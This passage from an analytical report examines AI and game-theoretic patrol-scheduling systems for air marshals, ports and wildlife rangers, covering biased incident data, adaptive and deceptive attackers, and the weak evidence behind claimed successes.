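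To find inflated scores, an auditor can rescore a random sample of sites in person, or check whether scores jumped after the agency began to tie money to them. The Coast Guard's yearly comparison with national averages can also expose a single office that exaggerates. GUARDS's central formula has the advantage of relying on facts, which are easier to check than ratings. In Boston, the values for PROTECT came from outside analysts, who were not responsible for any of the piers. IRIS saved the inputs behind each schedule, so an auditor could at least see which values staff had edited. No published account of these systems reports an audit that looked for deliberate inflation.

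### Orders from above

Senior officials can redirect patrols openly, and they usually have the authority to. Even a short-lived order can disrupt a schedule. In late July 2003, the TSA planned to cut how many flights air marshals covered, then found another $9 million and reinstated the full program on 31 July. DHS OIG (2004) reports that the number of covered flights still fell by as much as 17% and did not return to normal until 6 August, because the scheduling process was too complex for staff to restore the flights they had already dropped.

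Quiet Skies redirected marshals for much longer, sending them to follow selected passengers, whom the House Oversight Committee (2024) describes as "unknown higher risk". The Boston Globe made the program public in 2018. According to Democracy Now!, it had been running since 2012, and marshals noted whether passengers slept, sweated heavily or kept going to the bathroom.

The security argument for the program is that a flight's value depends mainly on the aircraft and the route, while the danger may come from one person on board. If an agency can identify that person, it makes sense to put marshals on the flight, even if the usual schedule would leave it uncovered. The TSA selected passengers with rules, which Casaretti says it modeled on a customs system for choosing whom to inspect at the border. The TSA told the journalist Matt Taibbi that matching a rule was not in itself derogatory information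 about anyone.

That is a good use of marshals only if enough attackers would match the rules. Suppose managers take the marshal in the four-flight example off his normal schedule one day in five to follow passengers elsewhere. If nobody adjusts the rest of the schedule, the worst expected loss rises from 3.21 to 4.37. If staff enter only four-fifths of a marshal in the program, it moves some of his remaining days to flight C, and the worst expected loss is 3.86. Even with that adjustment, and even if a marshal always stops an attacker he is following, the change reduces the expected loss only if more than one attacker in six matches the rules. An attacker who worked out the rules could also send someone who didn't match them.

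Marshals doubted that the rules worked. Casaretti told the 2024 hearing that, as far as his association knew, no Quiet Skies mission had identified a terrorist or uncovered a plot. An inspector at the border can question a traveler who matches a rule and quickly clear up a false alarm, but a marshal on a plane could only watch. Casaretti also said his members received no proper briefing and no specific task.

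Supporters can reply that marshals exist to prevent attacks, so arrests are a poor measure of their work. Roderick Allison, then the service's director, made this argument about air marshals in general in 2015. The argument is weaker for Quiet Skies, because attackers can be deterred only by something they know or suspect, and the program was secret for its first six years. Its distinct purpose was to find dangerous people whom nobody had identified, and an agency can count how many it finds.

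*Examining the Weaponization of the Quiet Skies Program* (2026), the record of a Senate Homeland Security Committee hearing in September 2025, shows that the program's critics came from both parties. The Republican chairman, Rand Paul, said that marshals had watched Tulsi Gabbard, a former member of Congress, on at least five domestic flights in 2024. A lawyer for the whistleblowers said that the TSA had added her to the program the day after she criticized Kamala Harris on television. He also mentioned another explanation, which officials had leaked to the New York Times, that she had attended a conference at the Vatican with someone on a watch list. He didn't believe it, because another former congressman had also attended and apparently wasn't followed. The public record doesn't settle which explanation is right.

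The senior Democrat, Gary Peters, was more concerned about the wider passenger screening system. His staff had counted at least 22 ways a traveler could end up with extra checks, and he said the checks fell especially on Arab, Muslim and South Asian Americans. Abed Ayoub, who leads an Arab American civil rights group, added that people on screening lists have no reliable way to find out why they are listed or to get off.

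It is hard to tell how much Quiet Skies took from other flights. Senator Joni Ernst said it cost $200 million a year and had covered more than 180,000 flights since 2018, or about 70 a day. A congressman at the 2024 hearing said the marshals covered 5 to 6% of daily flights overall, which would be about 1,400 of the 26,000 flights a day that Allison mentioned in 2015. Quiet Skies would then have accounted for about one covered flight in twenty, but more than a quarter of the service's $735 million budget for 2023. Larger teams and extra staff at airports might explain some of the difference, though at least one of the figures may be wrong.

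Kristi Noem, the secretary of homeland security, ended Quiet Skies in 2025. Marshals can still be ordered to follow particular people, because the program was only one source of what the service calls special mission coverage. A serving marshal testified that colleagues had followed his wife, who was never in Quiet Skies, on about 13 such missions between 2021 and 2023 after the FBI wrongly listed her as having entered the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

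An auditor would need to know who added each passenger, under which rule and on what evidence, to tell a sound redirection from a wasteful or political one. The auditor could then count how many of the people added under each rule proved dangerous, and compare that with a random sample of travelers. The TSA had internal oversight offices, but nobody at either hearing cited such an evaluation. Casaretti said that a law already required the TSA to tell Congress what intelligence it used to assign marshals to missions, and that his association was still waiting for the report years later.

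## Learning from incident data when adversaries adapt

Terrorist attacks are too rare to show how attackers choose among an airport's terminals, so security agencies have to ask experts. Poachers, however, set wire snares week after week, and rangers record where they find the snares. Agencies can use these records to estimate where poachers attack and send patrols there, without asking experts what poachers want. But the records omit the snares that rangers miss, and poachers may go elsewhere in response to the patrols.

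PAWS, the system for wildlife rangers, has the longest public record of using this approach. Its first version relied more on a game-theoretic model than on incident data, and its first problem was the terrain.

### Routes across water and steep slopes

*PAWS* (Fang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) describes a three-day test of a patrol-planning program in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park in the spring of 2014. The program divided the park into grid cells and assumed that a poacher gained most where animals were densest. It had no terrain data, and one of its routes crossed a body of water, so the rangers walked along the shore instead.

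On a four-day patrol in a Malaysian forest that November, the program's route led north, but the slopes were so steep that the rangers went northwest, where the ground rose more gently. Harvard SEAS's *Outsmarting poachers* (2019) reports that rangers on a trip to Malaysia refused to follow the suggested routes at all.

The researchers joined some patrols and then redesigned the program around a kind of street map. They kept one-square-kilometer cells as the poacher's targets but divided each cell into pieces 50 meters across. The program links these pieces into paths along ridges, streams and riverbanks, which animals, poachers and rangers all prefer. It counts each kilometer of ascent on gentle slopes as eight extra kilometers of flat walking, and rules out slopes steeper than 30 degrees. A day's route must start and end at the camp and be equivalent to at most 10 kilometers of flat walking.

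Even with data, someone had to choose values. For the first Malaysian patrol, the researchers valued each cell by a weighted sum of the animals and human activity recorded there, which required deciding how much weight to give a tiger track relative to an old campsite. The redesigned program allowed for uncertainty about these values by giving each cell a range, wider where rangers had patrolled less, and choosing patrols by minimax regret.

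In the redesigned system's first 130 kilometers of patrols, rangers found 0.86 signs of human activity per kilometer, compared with 0.57 on 625 kilometers of earlier patrols. Fang and colleagues say this isn't a fair comparison, because the earlier patrols were surveying tigers. The rate was higher, at 1.09, on 20 kilometers of routes through areas where the rangers had never been. That is only about 22 signs, but it suggests that the old records had missed a good deal of human activity.

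### What rangers miss

Suppose a park has 10 snares in open grassland and 10 in dense forest. The same amount of patrolling finds 80% of the snares in the grassland and 20% of those in the forest. The patrol records then list 8 snares in the grassland and 2 in the forest, although poachers use both areas equally.

A naive learner treats these counts as the level of poaching and divides the next season's patrols in the same ratio. The table shows four seasons under this rule, assuming that poachers always replace missing snares and that each additional unit of patrolling finds the same proportion of the remaining snares.

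| Season | Patrol time in zones 1 and 2 | Snares found in zones 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 50% | 8.0, 2.0 |
| 2 | 80%, 20% | 9.2, 0.9 |
| 3 | 92%, 8% | 9.5, 0.4 |
| 4 | 96%, 4% | 9.5, 0.2 |

Each season's data seem to confirm the previous season's decision. The rangers have almost stopped visiting a zone with half the park's snares, but the total number of snares they find has fallen only from 10 to 9.7, so a manager who watches only that figure has no reason to worry.

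Studies of predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen, describe the same feedback loop. Police record more offenses where they patrol more, and a program trained on those records sends officers back to the same streets.

If the detection rates are known, the learner can correct for them by dividing the number of snares found in each zone by that zone's rate. Both 8/0.8 and 2/0.2 give 10. Although the zones have equal numbers of snares, the rangers would remove the most, 10.2, by spending about two-thirds of their time in zone 1, where they find more per hour. The naive learner correctly favored zone 1 but shifted too much patrol time there.

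In practice, nobody knows the detection rates. PAWS's designers have tried several ways around this.

One approach is to trust long empty patrols more than short ones. A recorded snare proves poaching, but short patrols that find nothing are only weak evidence that there was none. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) uses a method called iWare-E, which trains a series of models on the same data. The first uses every record. Each of the others discards empty patrols below a certain length, and the last keeps only the longest ones, but all the models keep every patrol that found signs of poaching. The program then combines their predictions, using weights chosen to fit data held back from training.

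The researchers tested the method on past records from Queen Elizabeth, Uganda's Murchison Falls National Park and Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random cell where rangers found poaching above a random cell where they didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. iWare-E raised the score by 0.1 on average, and the best version reached about 0.70 at Murchison Falls, 0.72 at Queen Elizabeth and 0.78 at Srepok. Signs of poaching were particularly rare in Srepok's data, appearing in only 0.36% of records, partly because its rangers travel by motorbike, which makes hidden snares easy to miss.

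Another method, the occupancy model from ecology, estimates the detection rate from repeated visits. If rangers find a snare in a cell on any visit in a given month, poachers must have been there that month, so the month's other visits to that cell show how often rangers miss what is there. The estimated rate then determines how much an empty visit should lower the estimated chance that a cell contains snares. Suppose that chance is 50% before a patrol finds nothing. It falls to 17% if the detection rate is 80%, but only to 44% if the rate is 20%. At the lower rate, it is still 25% after five empty visits.

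This calculation treats the visits as independent, which is doubtful when rangers remove the snares they find. A second visit may then find nothing because the first one succeeded, and the model would underestimate the detection rate.

Neither method produces information about places that nobody visits, so some patrols have to go there. Fang and colleagues let managers set how often PAWS chooses a route through mostly unpatrolled land. These routes take more effort, because rangers have to check the map, look for water and get around unexpected obstacles. But without them, poachers could learn which areas rangers never enter.

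Xu and colleagues took the opposite approach in their patrol planner. It scores each cell as follows, with an uncertainty between 0 and 1:

*score = predicted chance of a find × (1 − β × uncertainty)*

A manager who dislikes risk sets β near 1. At β = 1, two cells that both have a 30% chance of a find but uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.6 score 0.27 and 0.12, so the patrol goes to the less uncertain cell. This has some merit, because rangers like patrols that find something. But uncertainty is highest where rangers have seldom been, so the rule keeps them away from those areas.

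According to the paper's abstract, planning for uncertainty increased snare detection by an average of 30%. The researchers calculated that figure rather than measuring it on patrols. They scored both sets of plans with the formula that penalizes uncertainty, so the plans designed for that formula were bound to score higher.

### Field tests of the predictions

Early tests of the prediction models in Uganda produced striking finds but weak evidence. According to Harvard SEAS, Tambe's team first piloted the tool in 2016 and sent rangers to a hotspot they had not patrolled before, where they found an elephant with its tusks cut off and, nearby, a roll of elephant snares. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes a first test in two rarely patrolled areas of Queen Elizabeth, then an eight-month test in 27 areas with high or low predicted risk. Xu and colleagues call the first test inconclusive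 because it had no control group, and point out that only 9% of the areas in the second test were high-risk.

The researchers' own tests used three levels of predicted risk. At Murchison Falls, they picked two-by-two-kilometer blocks that rangers had seldom patrolled. At Srepok, they discarded the more heavily patrolled half of the three-by-three-kilometer blocks, then chose five each from the top, middle and bottom fifths of predicted risk. In both parks, they told rangers where to go but not each block's risk level.

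The table gives results for individual one-square-kilometer cells. The last two columns follow from the paper's figures for distance walked or ridden.

| Test | Predicted risk | Cells with signs of poaching | Km per cell | Cells with signs per 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | High | 6 of 18 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| | Medium | 5 of 21 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| | Low | 2 of 10 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
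| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | High | 17 of 36 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| | Medium | 7 of 34 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| | Low | 1 of 13 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | High | 14 of 42 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| | Medium | 5 of 40 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| | Low | 0 of 36 | 2.3 | 0 |

In a second round at Srepok, in February and March 2019, rangers found signs in 7 of 22 high-risk cells, 2 of 25 medium-risk cells and none of the low-risk ones.

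Xu and colleagues compare the share of cells with signs, which rises with predicted risk in every round. At Murchison Falls, however, rangers also patrolled the high-risk cells much more thoroughly, and the paper shows that they find more when they walk further. Over both rounds, they found signs in 23 high-risk cells over 269 kilometers and in 15 other cells over 173 kilometers, which is almost the same rate per kilometer. This rate penalizes heavily patrolled cells, because a cell counts only once however many snares it holds, so walking further in the same cell adds little. Still, much of the Ugandan result could be due to patrol effort.

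The researchers take the extra effort as a sign that the rangers already sensed which areas were worth patrolling. The rangers may also have stayed longer where they started finding things.

The Cambodian test is much better evidence because patrol effort in the first round was nearly equal at all three risk levels. Knowing the predictions would have helped these rangers, who patrolled 84 kilometers in low-risk cells and found nothing.

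Rangers at Srepok also removed more than a thousand snares in the first month, compared with their usual two or three hundred. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the number of rangers there had more than doubled between 2016 and 2018. Xu and colleagues warn against comparing test results with past averages when staffing changes.

### Generative models of poaching

In *Generative AI Against Poaching*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply a generative model called WildFlow to the same records. It predicts poaching for a whole group of neighboring cells at once. A simple linear model produces an initial map, which a neural network then adjusts step by step, using what it has learned about how risk in one cell relates to risk nearby. Starting from this map instead of random noise reduces the amount of data the network needs. A separate occupancy model estimates how likely rangers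 are to detect poaching where it occurs.

The researchers trained WildFlow on three years of records at a time and tested it on the following year. They used a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when a model ranks the few cells with finds above the rest. The table gives averages over five test years at Murchison Falls.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| WildFlow | 0.411 |
| Best competing neural network | 0.384 |
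| WildFlow started from random noise | 0.372 |
| Linear model with the detection correction | 0.367 |
| WildFlow without the detection correction | 0.297 |

The detection correction matters more than the generative model. Without the correction, WildFlow does worse than the simple linear model that has it. At Queen Elizabeth, WildFlow scored 0.205, and the linear model, the best of its competitors, scored 0.186.

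Nobody had tested WildFlow in the field when the paper appeared. Kong and colleagues planned pilots at Murchison Falls and in Nigeria's Cross River National Park, again with three risk levels hidden from rangers. They planned to keep patrol effort similar across the levels and count snares per kilometer, which would remove the main weakness of the earlier Murchison Falls test.

Work on planning the patrols themselves also hasn't gone beyond calculation. In 2025, Kong and several of the same colleagues published a method that uses a generative model to plan patrols that remain effective when the model's predictions are wrong. They say the method doesn't account for snares that patrols miss and that its only input is past patrol effort. Sinha's 2026 work on risk-averse attackers is also limited to calculation.

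### Poachers who move and fish vendors who learn

A model trained on last year's poaching predicts next year's poaching well only if poachers keep the same habits. Kong and colleagues cite earlier studies that found patrols reduce poaching in a cell but push some of it into neighboring cells. Their own results fit this pattern, since WildFlow beat the linear model by the widest margin in cells whose neighbors had been heavily patrolled, where displaced poachers would go. But WildFlow also did especially well near patrol posts, where records are more plentiful and accurate, so its results are only weak evidence of displacement.

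Displacement makes patrols look more effective than they are. Suppose the number of snares in a heavily patrolled cell falls from 10 to 4, but 5 more appear in a neighboring cell that rangers don't visit. Rangers record a reduction of 6, but the real reduction is 1. PAWS's prediction models include the previous period's patrol effort in each cell, so they can capture the deterrent effect of patrols. But most treat each cell separately, so they can't capture where displaced poachers go.

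The most detailed evidence on how offenders adapt comes from fish markets. Every September, Chile bans the sale of hake, an overfished species, while the fish reproduce. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) ran a randomized trial with the national fisheries agency during the 2015 ban. The trial involved no AI system, but it tested the same choice a patrol scheduler faces.

The trial covered 106 groups of vendors that move together between several street markets during the week. Inspectors visited 83 of the groups, 39 on a regular schedule and 44 on days that the researchers varied at random. Some groups had one visit a week and others had more. Vendors the inspectors caught lost their fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. To measure sales, the researchers sent people posing as customers, who tried to buy hake about 900 times.

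The table shows how inspections changed the chance that a shopper could buy hake in any form, compared with the chance at vendors who had neither inspections nor an information campaign.

| Type of inspection | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Predictable schedule | −6, not significant |
| Unpredictable schedule | −19 |
| More frequent visits | −7, not significant |
| One visit a week | −16, borderline |

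The difference between predictable and unpredictable visits is statistically significant (*p* = 0.036). Unlike the Rajasthan drunk-driving trial, this one compared schedules with the same number of visits to the same people. But it doesn't completely isolate the effect of unpredictability. Vendors are in different markets on different days, so varying the day also spread the visits over more markets.

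Vendors appear to have learned which markets were safe. In the second half of the month, a given vendor sold more hake in markets where she had not met an inspector than in markets where she had. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because the agency itself chose which of a group's markets to visit.

Many vendors also learned to get past inspections by concealing or disguising the hake they sold. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold it in inspected areas did this. No vendor did so in uninspected areas more than 10 kilometers from an inspected one, but about 4% did in nearer uninspected areas, so word may have spread.

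Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the results with a model in which vendors learn from each visit both that inspectors are likely to come and what they overlook. An invented example shows why the second lesson matters. Suppose a vendor gains $40 a day by selling hake, leaving aside the value of any confiscated fish. If the fine is $200, she stops selling openly once she thinks the chance of a visit is above 20%. If concealment costs her $4 a day and works in 70% of inspections, she will keep selling in secret until she thinks that chance is above 60%.

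More visits could therefore do less good, at least for a while, which the paper presents as a finding. The evidence is weak, since the 9-point gap between frequent and weekly visits could easily be chance (*p* = 0.28). In the model's simulations, frequent visits also do better in the end, once vendors have nothing more to learn.

In some areas, the agency also sent letters and flyers asking shoppers not to buy hake during the ban. Among vendors without inspections, this reduced sales by about 13 percentage points, though the estimate is imprecise, and none of them used concealment. In security-game terms, the campaign lowered the attacker's reward instead of raising coverage, so the attacker had less to evade. The Chilean government later chose to expand the campaign.

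A short trial of a prediction system can easily miss this kind of learning. *Leveraging AI for fine-grained food safety risk forecasting in sparse data conditions* (2026) reports a one-month field experiment in Hangzhou, China, in October 2024, in which inspectors followed either an expert plan or one guided by predicted risk. Sellers in Chile changed their behavior within a month, but they met the inspectors repeatedly. Food sellers who see one inspector a season would need much longer to adapt.

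### Attackers who feign preferences

The fish vendors adapted to the inspections they experienced. An attacker who knows that the defender learns from his choices could also choose targets to mislead her. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, illustrate this with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds and nothing if the guard is there. A successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker at A and 1 at B.

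If the defender knows this, she makes the two targets equally attractive to him:

3(1 − *a*) = 1(1 − *b*), with *b* = 1 − *a*, which gives *a* = 3/4

He attacks A, expects to gain 0.75, and costs her 0.25 on average.

But if she has to learn his values by trying different coverages and seeing where he attacks, he can behave throughout as if A were worth only 1 to him. She then concludes that he values both targets equally and covers each half the time. He keeps attacking A, which is also a best choice for an attacker with those values, so his attacks don't reveal the deception. His gain doubles to 1.5, and her loss doubles to 0.5.

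In this example, the attacker pretends that the game is zero-sum. Gan and colleagues prove that a deceptive attacker can always do as well as possible by leading the defender to her maximin strategy, the coverage with the smallest worst-case loss. She could have calculated that coverage without any information about him, so her effort to learn was wasted.

This also limits the damage. As long as the attacker keeps up the act, the defender loses no more than if she had never tried to learn. The proof assumes he keeps it up because he expects to attack many times. But someone who plans a single large attack can drop the act at the end. In the warship example, he could behave for a long time as if he cared mainly about the ship, then strike the fuel terminal once the agency's boat was spending most of its time at the ship.

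Nguyen and Xu (2019) study the same kind of deception in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games* and report significant losses for the defender in their experiments. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) extend the result beyond security games in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*. They show that a follower can always calculate false payoffs that serve him about as well as any could.

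To counter this deception, Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit in advance to a policy, a rule that sets her coverage for each set of values she might learn. In the example, she could announce that if the attacker seems to value A and B equally, she will cover A half the time and B only 49% of the time. An attacker who really did value them equally would then strictly prefer B. To keep up the pretense, the deceptive attacker would have to attack B, where he gains only 0.51, less than the 0.75 he gets by being honest.

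That one exception isn't enough, because the attacker could instead behave as if A were worth 1.1 rather than 1, which would bring the defender's coverage of A to 52% and his gain to 1.43. The policy has to make every such lie unattractive, but each deviation from the best coverage leaves the defender worse off if the attacker was telling the truth. Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds the best policy against a known list of possible attackers. For other cases, they propose a rule modeled on quantal response. Both improved the defender's results in randomly generated games.

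A simpler protection is to plan for a range of attacker payoffs without updating it from the attacker's behavior, which leaves him nothing to manipulate. Gan and colleagues note that the resulting coverage is weaker when he is honest. A flexible learner, by contrast, can be misled. The neural network that Żychowski and Mańdziuk trained on past attacks needs no assumptions about the attacker's preferences, so it would also have no basis for rejecting false ones.

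The evidence for feigned preferences consists of proofs and simulated games. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues describe a case in their accounts of PAWS in the field. Feigning may be rare among poachers because one who avoids the best hunting ground to mislead rangers gives up animals now, while every other poacher shares the later benefit. Rangers also find only some of the snares, so they would miss much of the misleading evidence. A single well-organized group that attacks repeatedly and knows how the defender learns would have more to gain from feigning.

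### Finds as a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. PAWS's planner is exposed to the simplest form of this problem even if poachers never try to deceive anyone. In the version that Xu and colleagues describe, the rangers score 1 for each attack they detect. A patrol that deters every poacher from a cell therefore scores 0 there, while one that lets poachers keep coming and finds half their snares scores well.

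A program that maximized this score over the long run could score higher by leaving some poaching undeterred. Xu and colleagues chose the objective because each snare removed may save an animal. Over a few months, while poachers' habits are slow to change, the goals of removing snares and deterring poaching mostly agree, but they diverge as deterrence starts to work. An agency could instead score each patrol by the estimated number of snares left in the park, though that estimate depends on uncertain detection rates.

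In the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, an opponent changes the measure because he knows that someone is acting on it. Feigned preferences are a theoretical example, and the Chilean vendors are a real one. In areas with inspections but no information campaign, the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake fell by 18 points relative to the control group. The share selling it in any form fell by only 13 points, an estimate that is not statistically significant. An agency that relied on what its inspectors could see would have overstated its success by more than a third. The researchers found the gap because they also used mystery shoppers, and vendors didn't know that the shoppers were collecting data.

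## Measuring whether the patrols serve the objective

The Chilean researchers could check the inspectors' figures because vendors sell hake every day and anyone can try to buy it. Most patrol-scheduling systems exist to prevent terrorist attacks, which are so rare that an agency can go decades without learning whether its patrols make any difference.

### Why quiet years prove little

Suppose terrorists attack a certain airport once every 20 years on average, at random times. The chance of five years without an attack is then e<sup>−5/20</sup>, or 0.78. If a new patrol schedule halves the risk, the chance rises to 0.88. An evaluator might start out thinking the schedule is equally likely to have halved the risk or done nothing. After five years without an attack, the evaluator should raise the probability that it halved the risk from 50% to only 53%. Reaching 95% would take about 118 years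 without an attack. If terrorists attacked at least once in the five years, the probability should fall from 50% to 35%, which wouldn't settle the question either.

Comparing many airports helps, but it can still fail to show that the program reduces attacks. Suppose 20 airports use the program and 20 don't. Over five years, the group without it would suffer an average of five attacks in total, and the group with it two and a half. In 23% of such trials, the group with the program would suffer at least as many attacks as the other by chance.

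In *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (2010), Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, including developers of the ARMOR system at LAX, discuss what an agency could measure instead. Their list includes attacks foiled, attacks deterred, the money and people an attacker would need, the likely damage, the cost of the defenses and expert opinion. They consider deterrence generally impossible to measure directly because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the patrols. Police could run the program only on some days and compare the results, but Taylor and colleagues consider this impractical and possibly unethical.

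A red team, a group of security staff who try to get past the defenses, is the closest thing to a mystery shopper. Someone has to warn some guards so that nobody gets hurt, which makes the test less realistic. A single attempt also may not be typical.

Taylor and colleagues also rate each kind of test for accuracy, giving game-theoretic analysis a high rating and red teams a low one, partly because calculations are precise and repeatable. But a precise calculation can still solve the wrong problem, so field comparisons are the best available evidence of whether an objective is right. Before-and-after records are weaker evidence, and simulations are somewhat weaker still.

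### Simulations that share the program's assumptions

Tsai and colleagues compared IRIS, the air marshals' program, with two simpler ways of choosing flights. Giving every legal tour the same chance of a marshal did 19% worse than IRIS, and weighting the chances by each tour's value to the attacker did 9% worse. In the ARMOR simulation described at the start, three dog teams following ARMOR's schedule did better than six spread evenly over the terminals.

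Such margins depend on the payoffs. To explain the weighted rule, Tsai and colleagues use an example with two marshals and 11 flights, one worth 100 and the others worth 10 each. The rule puts a marshal on the valuable flight every day and covers each of the others 10% of the time. If the game is zero-sum and marshals can board any flight, the worst expected loss is 9. The best possible coverage reduces it to 8.91, so the weighted rule is only 1% worse here. Spreading the marshals evenly across the flights would raise the worst expected loss to about 82.

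In both simulations, the researchers scored the schedules with the same payoffs used to make them. This can be misleading because any error in the payoffs also affects the score, as it would if someone entered 2 instead of 6 for C in the earlier three-target example.

| Plan | Worst loss in the simulation | Worst loss in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best coverage for the values entered | 2.86 | 6.00 |
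| In proportion to the values entered | 3.75 | 5.25 |
| Equal coverage | 6.67 | 6.67 |

The program's plan ranks first in the simulation by a wide margin, but the cruder plan in the second row is actually better because it sends some patrols to C. Running the simulation more times would give the same wrong ranking.

Testing whether the schedule changes when the payoffs do can help, but only if the changes to the payoffs resemble the mistakes people make. Taylor and colleagues multiplied all of the police's losses from successful attacks by four. ARMOR's schedule stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. This is a weak test because it scales every target's loss equally. In the three-target example, it couldn't change the coverage. People are more likely to misjudge one target relative to the others, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrary changes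 to the payoffs can change the schedule arbitrarily. The noise tests on PROTECT, the Coast Guard's system, varied more of the model but still took the agency's own values as correct.

Laboratory games replace the simulated attacker with real people, which tests the model of the attacker but not the values. The evidence for ARMOR from these games is mixed. Taylor and colleagues report that its schedules did better than an even spread in every condition they tested. But in the COBRA experiments, which used a similar game of pirates and treasure, the algorithm ARMOR used at LAX sometimes did worse than choosing doors at random.

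### Guns and arrests at LAX

Taylor and colleagues also list seven stops in January 2009 at which officers at ARMOR's checkpoints found guns. On 9 January they found 22 firearms, some loaded. The officers made five arrests across the seven stops, with none at three of them. Taylor and colleagues call the data encouraging but not conclusive, and add that potential attackers seem to be "caught at a high rate."

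That goes further than the evidence. Nothing in the list suggests that any of these people planned an attack, and a rate can only be called high in comparison with another rate. Going by the number of vehicles inspected since August 2007, officers found guns in roughly one vehicle in 2,400 that month. There is no matching figure from before ARMOR because the police considered arrest statistics too sensitive to share with the researchers.

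The checkpoints changed in other ways. Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day and left it in place all day. Afterwards, a larger security budget paid for several, which moved during the day. Extra checkpoints would find more guns under almost any schedule. In his 2022 slides, Tambe charts drug, firearm and other violations before ARMOR and in each year from 2008 to 2010, but he labels the comparison "Not Controlled."

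Even with good records, a rise in arrests could mean several things. The numbers in this table are invented.

| What changed | Guns brought to the airport | Share found | Arrests | Guns missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 10% | 4 | 36 |
| Better detection | 40 | 20% | 8 | 32 |
| More crime | 80 | 10% | 8 | 72 |
| Officers start looking for drugs too | 40 | 10% | 8, half for drugs | 36 |
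| Better detection, and most carriers stay away | 10 | 20% | 2 | 8 |

Arrests double in each of the three middle rows, but the number of missed guns falls a little in one, doubles in another and stays the same in the third. The airport does best in the last row, where arrests fall by half.

Taylor and colleagues suggest comparing arrests at checkpoints with arrests by other airport security. If crime has risen, both should go up. If only checkpoint arrests rise, the checkpoints have probably improved. The comparison is a sensible way to rule out the third row, but it would credit ARMOR for the extra checkpoints. Counting guns found per thousand vehicles would mostly correct for that.

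The remaining evidence consists of opinions. Pita and colleagues quote James Butts, the airport's police director, as saying that the new placement "makes travelers safer." His assistant chief, Erroll Southers, told a congressional hearing that LAX was safer than it had been 18 months earlier, partly because of ARMOR. Taylor and colleagues mention an outside review by Israeli transportation security experts, who concluded that ARMOR was a key part of the airport's defenses. Such experts would probably notice an obvious flaw, such as an unguarded terminal, but are less likely to notice that the value assigned to one terminal should have been a third higher.

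### PROTECT's records in Boston

The Coast Guard itself evaluated PROTECT in Boston, and An and colleagues published parts of the evaluation. They charted how often boats visited each patrol area on each day of the week. The weekly dip described earlier disappeared with PROTECT. Before PROTECT, an important area might get more visits than a minor one on some days and fewer on others, but afterwards important areas consistently got more.

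This is good evidence that crews carried out the plan, which a simulation can't provide. It is weaker evidence that the patrols became steadier, because the Coast Guard had also switched to fewer areas with more targets in each. Merging areas is enough to make the counts vary less relative to their size. If three areas each get about four visits on a given weekday, chance typically moves each count by two, or 50%. Merged into one area, they get about 12 visits, and chance typically moves that count by 3.5, or 29%.

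The Coast Guard also asked its mock attacker team to judge the port from the viewpoint of someone with ties to al-Qaeda, once before PROTECT and once after. The team concluded that the patrols had become a better deterrent, but An and colleagues give no scores. The team's advice had shaped PROTECT, so it was not a neutral judge. The team had also improved the instructions to boat crews at about the same time, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the software from that of the new instructions.

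Crews also reported more illicit activity, which An and colleagues take as a sign that the model works. Before PROTECT, there had been no documented reports. In a large port, this more likely means that nobody recorded illegal activity than that there was none. PROTECT's objective also concerned terrorist attacks, and a rise in reports of other offenses is at best indirect evidence about attacks. Port businesses remarked that the Coast Guard seemed to be everywhere, although it had no more boats than before. If attackers had the same impression, the patrols may have deterred some of them.

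Tambe's slides summarize the Boston results as a "350% increase in defender expected utility," meaning the defender's expected payoff. Like the patrol schedules, this figure depends on the values in the model. It also depends on where zero falls on the payoff scale. A rise from −2 to 5, for example, is an increase of 350%. Adding 10 to every payoff would leave the best schedule unchanged, but the same rise would then be from 8 to 15, an increase of 88%.

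### Claims of money saved

Tambe's slides also put the savings at $30 million for ARMOR and $35 million for PROTECT. He attributes the figures to cost-benefit papers, but the slides don't show the calculation or the period it covers. In 2010, Taylor and colleagues had written that none of ARMOR's evaluations effectively measured what it cost to deploy.

Two studies describe how to estimate such figures. *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2020) sets out a method that counts all costs, from initial research to deployment, and applies it to ten research products developed for the Coast Guard. *Retrospective Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* states that costs are often easy to obtain but that estimates of security benefits are "fraught with uncertainty." Government analysts face the same difficulty when they have to justify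 major security regulations, and the research organization RAND helped run a workshop on it in 2011.

It is easy to arrive at a $30 million saving using assumptions that nobody can check. Suppose that without the program, an attack causing $1.2 billion of damage would happen once every 20 years on average. If the program halves the risk, it saves an expected $30 million a year. If it reduces the risk by only a tenth, it saves $6 million, and if attacks also come only once a century, it saves $1.2 million. As the calculation about quiet years showed, we can't tell which of these cases is true from experience at one airport.

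Another approach is to count the extra staff an agency would have needed to get the same protection without the program. The ARMOR simulation suggests that the program was worth at least three dog teams, whose pay an analyst could count as a saving. But that estimate again relies on the payoffs in the model, and the airport could spend the money on something else only if it actually employed fewer teams.

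### Interrupted patrols on the Los Angeles Metro

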